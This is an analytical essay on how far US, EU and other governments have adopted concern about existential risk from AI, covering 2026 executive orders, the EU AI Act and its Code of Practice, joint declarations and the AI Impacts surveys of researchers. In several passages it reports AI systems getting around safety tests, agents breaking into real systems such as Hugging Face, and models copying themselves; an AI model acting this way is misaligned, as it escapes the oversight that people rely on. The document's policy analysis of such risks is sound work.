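Two months earlier, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The designation in effect barred the company from federal contracts. By May, some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were looking for ways to give agencies access to Mythos.

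In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center test their models before release. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines before they can be sold. The same month, the White House shelved a first draft of an executive order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that this draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model and that some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

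Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian systems. He also told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The provisions on frontier models are closer to Biden's order.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
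|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Those whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold set by officials |
| Dangers used to define them | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Had to report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
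| Who sees the test methods | The standards agency was to publish guidance | The tests are classified |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order expressly rules out licensing |

Under the June order, a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not count as a "covered frontier model" unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

The stated reason for Trump's order was the threat of cyberattack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "new national security considerations" but never to extinction or loss of control. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three aims: stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

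Two commentators saw more in the change than this. Platformer concluded that officials had realized safety concerns "were no mere hand-wringing", and joked that the doomer industrial complex now included federal agencies. But an official who fears that Chinese hackers will use a model like Mythos against American power stations need not believe that AI could escape human control. Klare lists "rogue behavior by advanced AI models" among the developments that made the administration reconsider. This may be true of some officials, but nothing in the order reflects it. The best-known case of such behavior, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, came in July, a month after Trump signed the order.

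The national security memorandum that followed on 5 June covers the government's own use of AI. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum and directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", while Klare finds the government more cautious than before, because the memorandum also requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance of citizens.

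According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to the government, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The same passage requires a guarantee that no supplier or enemy can disable or alter a system without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. After the quarrel with Anthropic, these rules fairly clearly respond mainly to the worry that a company might take control of AI away from the government. Testing for reliability could still catch a system that ignored its orders, but no requirement in these summaries addresses permanent loss of human control.

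### Voluntary rules and a forced withdrawal

A week after the memorandum, the administration went further than its own order. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic's models came back online on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis published in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that in practice these steps amounted to the licensing that Trump had ruled out.

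British officials have no comparable power over a frontier developer, so the Trump administration scores higher than Britain on force. But the fourth degree of adoption, action with binding rules, also requires that the action address existential risk, and the administration has never publicly explained what danger it saw. In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration how it judged a model to be a security risk and what legal authority it was relying on. The senators objected on commercial grounds, writing that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

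The testing framework that Trump ordered in June was ready by the beginning of August, but the administration kept it secret. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the framework would apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which matches the wording of the order. In September, a coalition led by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that Congress needed to see the framework in order to legislate (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). Officials were still refusing to release it in early November, according to The Information. Testers may be checking for loss of control under the framework, but the administration can hardly be promoting public alarm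 about extinction if it keeps those tests secret.

### "Another Hoax"

In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senior colleagues supported the warning, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Trump responded on 14 September with six posts on his social network. According to AFP's report in RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he said he was exposing the hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", and compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

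Here Trump denied existential risk itself, not just the case for regulation. He described an AI takeover, the outcome that worries many safety researchers most, and said it would not happen. Yet he did not deny that AI companies could be dangerous. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes another post, in which Trump boasted that his administration had stopped people in AI, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". He seems to regard his government's interventions as proof that AI is under control.

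Vance was more careful. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI" and, when asked about the calls for a pause, replied, "It's something that we're concerned by". But he found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and thought their request might be "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not say what hidden purpose he suspected, though he had already suggested in Paris that regulation would protect established companies from competitors. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, and he also wanted to stay ahead of China.

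The previous week Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he expected the free market, cooperation within industry and engagement with government to reduce any harm. Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic. He told reporters at the same event that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

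Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, and his podcast co-hosts suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from freely available models, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks also demanded a halt to Anthropic's planned initial public offering until someone had investigated the departing researcher's claims.

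These responses are awkward for critics of existential-risk talk because the administration shares much of their suspicion. Kayser-Bril, Vance and Sacks all think that AI companies promote fears of extinction for commercial gain. They disagree about whether the companies hope to escape regulation of the harms they already cause, as Kayser-Bril thinks, or to obtain regulation that would burden their rivals, as Vance and Sacks think. The administration has therefore not adopted the view that critics accuse the companies of promoting.

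Officials may be less united than the president's posts suggest. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which repeats another outlet's reporting, describes an administration quietly split over whether to rein in AI. This is weak evidence by itself, though Vance's remarks fit it better than Trump's do. Even if many officials worry about loss of control, the government may not adopt that concern as policy.

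### Congress

Several members of Congress took the warnings more seriously. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, wrote that safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were breaking out of their laboratories while companies raced ahead anyway. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, who has usually opposed AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development.

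Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties and would establish federal oversight of advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, pausing advanced development until safety rules were in place. A legislator who worries only about hackers could support the first bill, but the second makes little sense unless its supporters think superintelligence might do irreparable damage. It therefore comes closer to the fourth degree of adoption than anything the executive branch has proposed under either president. If passed, it would create binding law on a danger that Biden's order mentioned in a single clause.

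Neither bill looked close to passing in September. AFP described Congress as apparently deadlocked. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged Congress divided and inactive, and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trump could also veto either bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

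### The September accord and the autumn

The White House produced an agreement with the companies instead of legislation. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI firms signed a statement of voluntary standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies expected to review their own risks and bring in external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against "unintended system access", apparently a response to that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

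Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on reducing it. The most likely explanation is that he distinguishes extinction from accidents that could embarrass the industry and, before the November elections, his party. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, notes that the accord took the place of new federal mandates. It is less demanding of companies than Biden's order was, since they face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

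Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the literature on existential risk, superintelligence is the danger. Trump uses the word as a more impressive name for a technology he wants to promote, so the number of official uses will be a misleading measure of concern in the United States after September 2026.

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (1 October 2026) argues that by treating American technological leadership as a matter of national security, the administration can reject any slowdown as strategically dangerous. On this reading, the administration has chosen to run the risk whether or not it believes the risk is real, so the headline is not evidence that it has accepted the researchers' warnings. Trump had still not reversed his dismissal of international guardrails when Burnham appealed for them at the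 end of November.

### What the record means for the first proposition

The US government came closest to adopting the view that AI threatens human existence between October 2023 and January 2025. Harris accepted the risk as possible, and Biden required companies to report on one way it could arise, but neither put it ahead of fraud, discrimination or lost jobs. A critic writing in 2024 could reasonably have said that the idea had begun to influence American policy.

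The executive branch's AI agenda has not reflected mainstream expert opinion on existential risk since Trump returned to office. The scale of adoption starts with officials who report that experts fear extinction, but Trump reports this fear in order to deny it, so he does not fit on the scale. His government has nevertheless intervened more forcefully against a frontier developer than Biden's did, because of concerns about cyberattacks and its authority over suppliers. Strong action on AI is therefore poor evidence of belief in existential risk. Axios wrote in May that the White House saw beating China in the AI race as "an existential priority", but the phrase referred to America's standing as a great power, not humanity's survival.

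## The European Union and joint statements by governments

Bareis and colleagues argue that the catastrophe narrative has reached policy, and one of their examples is Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union address of 13 September 2023. Von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws. She read the one-sentence extinction warning from May 2023 to the European Parliament and called the threats from AI very real. According to ANSA (2023), she attributed the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the United Nations panel on climate change.

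Elsewhere in the passage, EUbusiness reports, von der Leyen said her "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way. Commission officials had called for this for years. Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework* adds that she wanted minimum global standards for safe and ethical use. She accepted that extinction was possible, which is the second of the four degrees of adoption, but did not rank it above other risks.

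Even so, this was new for the Commission. Its 2020 white paper on AI dealt with discrimination, privacy, product safety and legal liability, and its 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. This supports Kayser-Bril's account, in which "AI risks" meant documented harms until 2023. The one small exception is a footnote in the 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group on AI. It gave superintelligence as an example of a possible long-term concern and added that many people thought it unrealistic. An earlier draft had given such concerns their own section, so advisers in Brussels had discussed the idea and mostly set it aside.

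### The two parts of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it follows the 2021 proposal and regulates AI according to its use. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or inferring employees' emotions at work. It treats others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, decides who gets credit or helps the police assess evidence. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly need labels, and most other software, such as spam filters, faces no new duties. These use-based rules address the harms that critics want governments to take seriously.

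The rules for general-purpose models came later, after ChatGPT had shown that one model could serve thousands of uses. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the Parliament insisted on binding rules. Under the resulting compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have more. Systemic risks are those that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and in California's law. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

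The definition could cover an existential catastrophe, but lawmakers seem to have had smaller harms in mind. In the Act's preamble, which explains the law but imposes no duties, they list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves. They also borrow the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control. They say a chain of harmful events could affect an entire city, but they mention no larger place.

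### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to explain how developers could meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups, the appointment that Bareis and colleagues cite as evidence of the narrative's influence. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the Code must always assess four risks:

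- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

The experts traced loss of control to causes such as deception, self-replication, self-improvement and the pursuit of power. No British or American federal rule describes these causes in such detail. But the Code does not rank loss of control above the other three risks, or require developers to consider whether loss of control could end in extinction.

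The drafting history gives the critics a better argument. The first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. The experts later took it off the compulsory list, so developers now have to consider it only when they look for further risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination, which already occurs, thus became less prominent than a harm that was then mostly hypothetical.

Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. As with the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, but it must now justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

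### One model above the threshold

Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three times the European threshold but well below California's. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. If it releases the model in Europe, it has the following duties.

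| Duty | Which general-purpose models | Harm mainly addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright | All | Ordinary |
| Document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it | All, with exceptions for some open models | Ordinary and catastrophic |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only | Catastrophic |
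| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Mostly catastrophic, but also large-scale harm to rights |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Ordinary and catastrophic |
| Protect the model against theft | Systemic risk only | Catastrophic |

If the model copied itself to an outside server, a company that had signed the Code would have five days to send the AI Office a first report. If a bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan, the rules on high-risk uses would apply to the bank's system, however much computing power was used to train the model. One model can therefore fall under both parts of the Act for different reasons.

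The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market and exempts research and development before that point. A company that used a model only to help build its successor might have few duties under the Act, even though the Code lists recursive self-improvement as a danger.

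The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same amendments postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

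As a result, Europe's rules on catastrophic risk are in force while many of its rules against unfair treatment by AI, such as biased hiring software, are not. The EU postponed these high-risk rules because companies had lobbied against their cost and the technical standards needed for compliance were late. It did not postpone them to concentrate on extinction, so the delay is not an example of the distortion that critics complain of.

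The EU has reached the fourth degree of adoption on loss of control, and its rules are more detailed and forceful than those of Britain or the United States. On existential risk itself, it has not gone beyond the acceptance in von der Leyen's speech.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Three years after that speech, von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently got around safety tests and broken into real systems, and that leading scientists and executives feared development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not mention extinction, although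 some of those scientists and executives had warned of it.

The call had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states took part. The heads of state of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and Singapore's prime minister also signed, so the statement was not purely Western. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the day after the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's absence is odd because Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

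The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The call does not specify who would make the testing mandatory, and none of the signatories promised a law. The EU already required evaluation of the most powerful models, so von der Leyen was partly asking other governments to adopt a similar requirement.

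The signatories reached the third degree of adoption on loss of control, because they treated it as a priority that demanded action "now", but they did not reach even the first degree on existential risk. Like the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute two months later, they could cite real incidents and did not need to speculate about the end of humanity. Leaving out extinction may also have made the call easier to sign.

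The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, wanted governments to do more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the proposed institution and the AI companies' offer to admit inspectors "excellent first steps". But he wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. He also asked governments to fund ways of monitoring AI hardware, which a future agreement between the United States and China would need, and warned them not to shield AI companies from legal liability.

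Brakel also claimed that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies could not manage AI risks alone. This gives the signatories too much credit, since Biden's order and the AI Act were already based on that idea. The demand for limits on self-improvement better shows how far apart campaigners and governments are. A government can want better incident reports without fearing that a runaway system could kill everyone, but those reports will not satisfy a campaigner who has that fear.

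### The Carolina Principles

Less than three weeks before the call, several of the same governments had endorsed an American text with a very different emphasis. On 2 September, ministers from the G20, which includes the EU as well as 19 countries, adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) at a meeting in North Carolina. They agreed to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, to add new regulation only where those rules have gaps, and to weigh what would be lost by delaying useful technology. An accompanying G20 statement on AI said that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Neither text mentions loss of control or extinction.

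The published Principles are not binding, do not mention AI by name, and do not ask members to avoid creating new bodies to oversee it. Reports of the agreement made it sound stricter. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported beforehand that American officials would press members not to create such bodies. Afterwards, The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the Principles called for this.

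Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU, all G20 members, also backed the September call. The two positions are compatible, because the Principles allow new rules for novel problems, and a model that breaks out of its tests is arguably one. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the more ordinary example of delivery drones, which existing aviation rules were not designed to handle. The two positions are harder to reconcile on institutions, since the G20 ministers wanted to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology while the call proposed international verification.

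Speakers at the meeting disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. The Star quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urging governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than the "theoretical and hypothetical" kind. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied in effect that the danger was no longer hypothetical. She pointed to recent attacks by rogue AI models and said governments should prepare for such risks together. G20 leaders will consider the Principles at their summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December.

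The Principles are poor evidence that Western governments agree on existential risk. They show that the United States could win unanimous support for a growth agenda, including from China and Russia. They also show that signing a broad, voluntary text can reveal little about a government's priorities.

### France and Canada

France changed its position more than any other large EU country. In 2023 it opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, and its Paris summit of February 2025 gave little attention to safety. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The version in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The risks it lists include "loss of control",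 cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not extinction.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk.

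Canada took part in both initiatives. When Støre invited Canadian prime minister Mark Carney to join the September call, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. But Canada's own AI bill, which mostly addressed ordinary harms from high-impact systems, had lapsed in January 2025. Canada therefore treats loss of control as a priority in its diplomacy, while France is also bound by EU rules that its government had tried to weaken.

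## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

Journalists and campaigners usually describe the typical AI researcher's view by saying that the median researcher gives about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad. That view could not be inferred from the extinction statement that Sunak and von der Leyen quoted in 2023.

The number comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version under the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) in October 2025. At the end of that month, Grace wrote in AI Impacts'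 *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared since, so the newest published answers are three years old.

### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and her colleagues wanted the views of people who publish AI research, whatever their views on risk. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who published papers in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, leaving 18,459 possible respondents. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50, or the same sum for charity, for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and sent several reminders. By 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered, a response rate of 15%.

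The survey software assigned most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This kept the survey short for each respondent and let the researchers try several wordings of a question on comparable groups. Everyone received one question about the overall impact of advanced AI and, near the end, one of three questions about extinction. Half got the most general version, and a quarter got each of the other two.

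AI Impacts says this design often leads people to look at the few hundred answers to one version and mistakenly conclude that the 5% figure is based on them alone. Of all respondents, 97% answered the overall-impact question, and 95% answered one of the extinction questions.

### Four wordings and their answers

For the overall-impact question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

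The three extinction questions did not include that assumption. Each began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause or the period:

- The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances".
- The loss-of-control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
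- The 100-year version repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years".

The outcome in these questions is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Grace and colleagues reported the following results for 2023.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread of the middle half | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not given | not given | 38% |
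| Extinction or similar, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 47% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points | 41% |

On the general question, the mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Even on the overall-impact question, where the mean was lowest, one in ten respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher.

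The median of 10% for loss of control is logically odd. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general. No individual respondent made this error, since different people answered each version of the question. The same gap had appeared a year earlier, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that it could come from chance differences between the groups or from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific, believable story more likely than a general description that includes it.

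Chance was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. It is a poor one for 2023. The two means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The wording probably raised the answers, but by less than the medians suggest. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The median stays at 5% when 47% of them give at least 10% but jumps to 10% when 51% do, so a difference of about four people in every hundred was enough to double it.

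### What a median of 5% means

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction. On the overall-impact question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. Researchers' views range from certainty that it will not happen to serious alarm, so "researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a poor summary.

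Some researchers who give high probabilities of an extremely bad outcome are optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. A minister could truthfully cite the survey as evidence both that most AI researchers are hopeful and that most see a real chance of disaster.

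AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. Newspapers that report a 5% chance of AI "wiping out" humanity therefore overstate what the respondents said. The figure better fits existential risk, which is a broader term.

### The same median since 2016

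The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal. This change matters little, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the rest. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) answered.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
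| "Extremely bad" impact, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely good" impact, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, general, median and mean | not asked | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Through loss of control, median and mean | not asked | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Want safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 5% median predates ChatGPT, the statement on extinction and the AI summits, so researchers did not get the idea from governments. A surge of alarm among researchers does not explain why ministers took up the subject in 2023 either, because the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. It fell even though respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner, with the date by which they gave machines an even chance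 of outperforming people at every task moving from 2060 to 2047.

The median was different when other researchers changed the questionnaire. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a slightly different question about extremely bad outcomes, and the median was 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

### Worry, priority and pace

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the 2023 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second at 79%. Authoritarian control of populations and dangerous groups using AI to make, for example, engineered viruses were both at 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. If mainstream opinion means what researchers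 worry about most, this survey supports the critics, although campaigners cite it against them.

The answers about safety research are more relevant to what researchers want governments to do. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give such research more priority than it had, including about a third who chose "much more". Based on this result, Pillay (2024) claimed in TIME that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, which overlooks the other 30%.

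The 70% is also weaker evidence about existential risk than it seems. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Its examples included studying long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier to interpret, and studying how policy could maximise AI's public benefits. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a further example about bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. A researcher who cares only about discriminatory hiring software could have chosen "much more". The question also covered only research and "society", not law or governments.

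Respondents were split on the speed of AI development, which campaigners want governments to limit. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% wanted it "much slower". Most respondents therefore did not want to slow down, even though they gave extinction a chance that many people would find alarming. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

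### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher expects. He argued that, with that assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, partly because the questionnaire did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

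Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the overall-impact question but not to the three extinction questions, which someone who thought high-level machine intelligence impossible could have answered with a zero. If the assumption had inflated the results, the answers to those three should have been lower, but their medians were the same or higher and their means were much higher. The objection still has some merit, because respondents answered other questions about high-level machine intelligence before the extinction questions, which could have made it seem more likely.

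Van Erven's complaint fares worse. The loss-of-control version did name a mechanism, though a vague one, and the answers went up.

A related suspicion is that the order of the questions primed people to think about doom. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would test this directly, but Grace does not report that comparison in the *FAQ*.

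Other critics point to AI Impacts' funders, which include Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. This is a fair reply to a charge of rigging, but it does not address the milder complaint, which Dietterich shares, that the questions reflect one community's interests. Grace responds to that complaint by arguing that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

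### Unstable answers and doubtful forecasts

Elsewhere in the same survey, small changes in wording had large effects. One group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, while a group asked about every *occupation* gave 2116. Grace and colleagues note that the two events are nearly the same and say they cannot explain the gap. The extinction answers look steady by comparison, with medians of 5% or 10% across four wordings.

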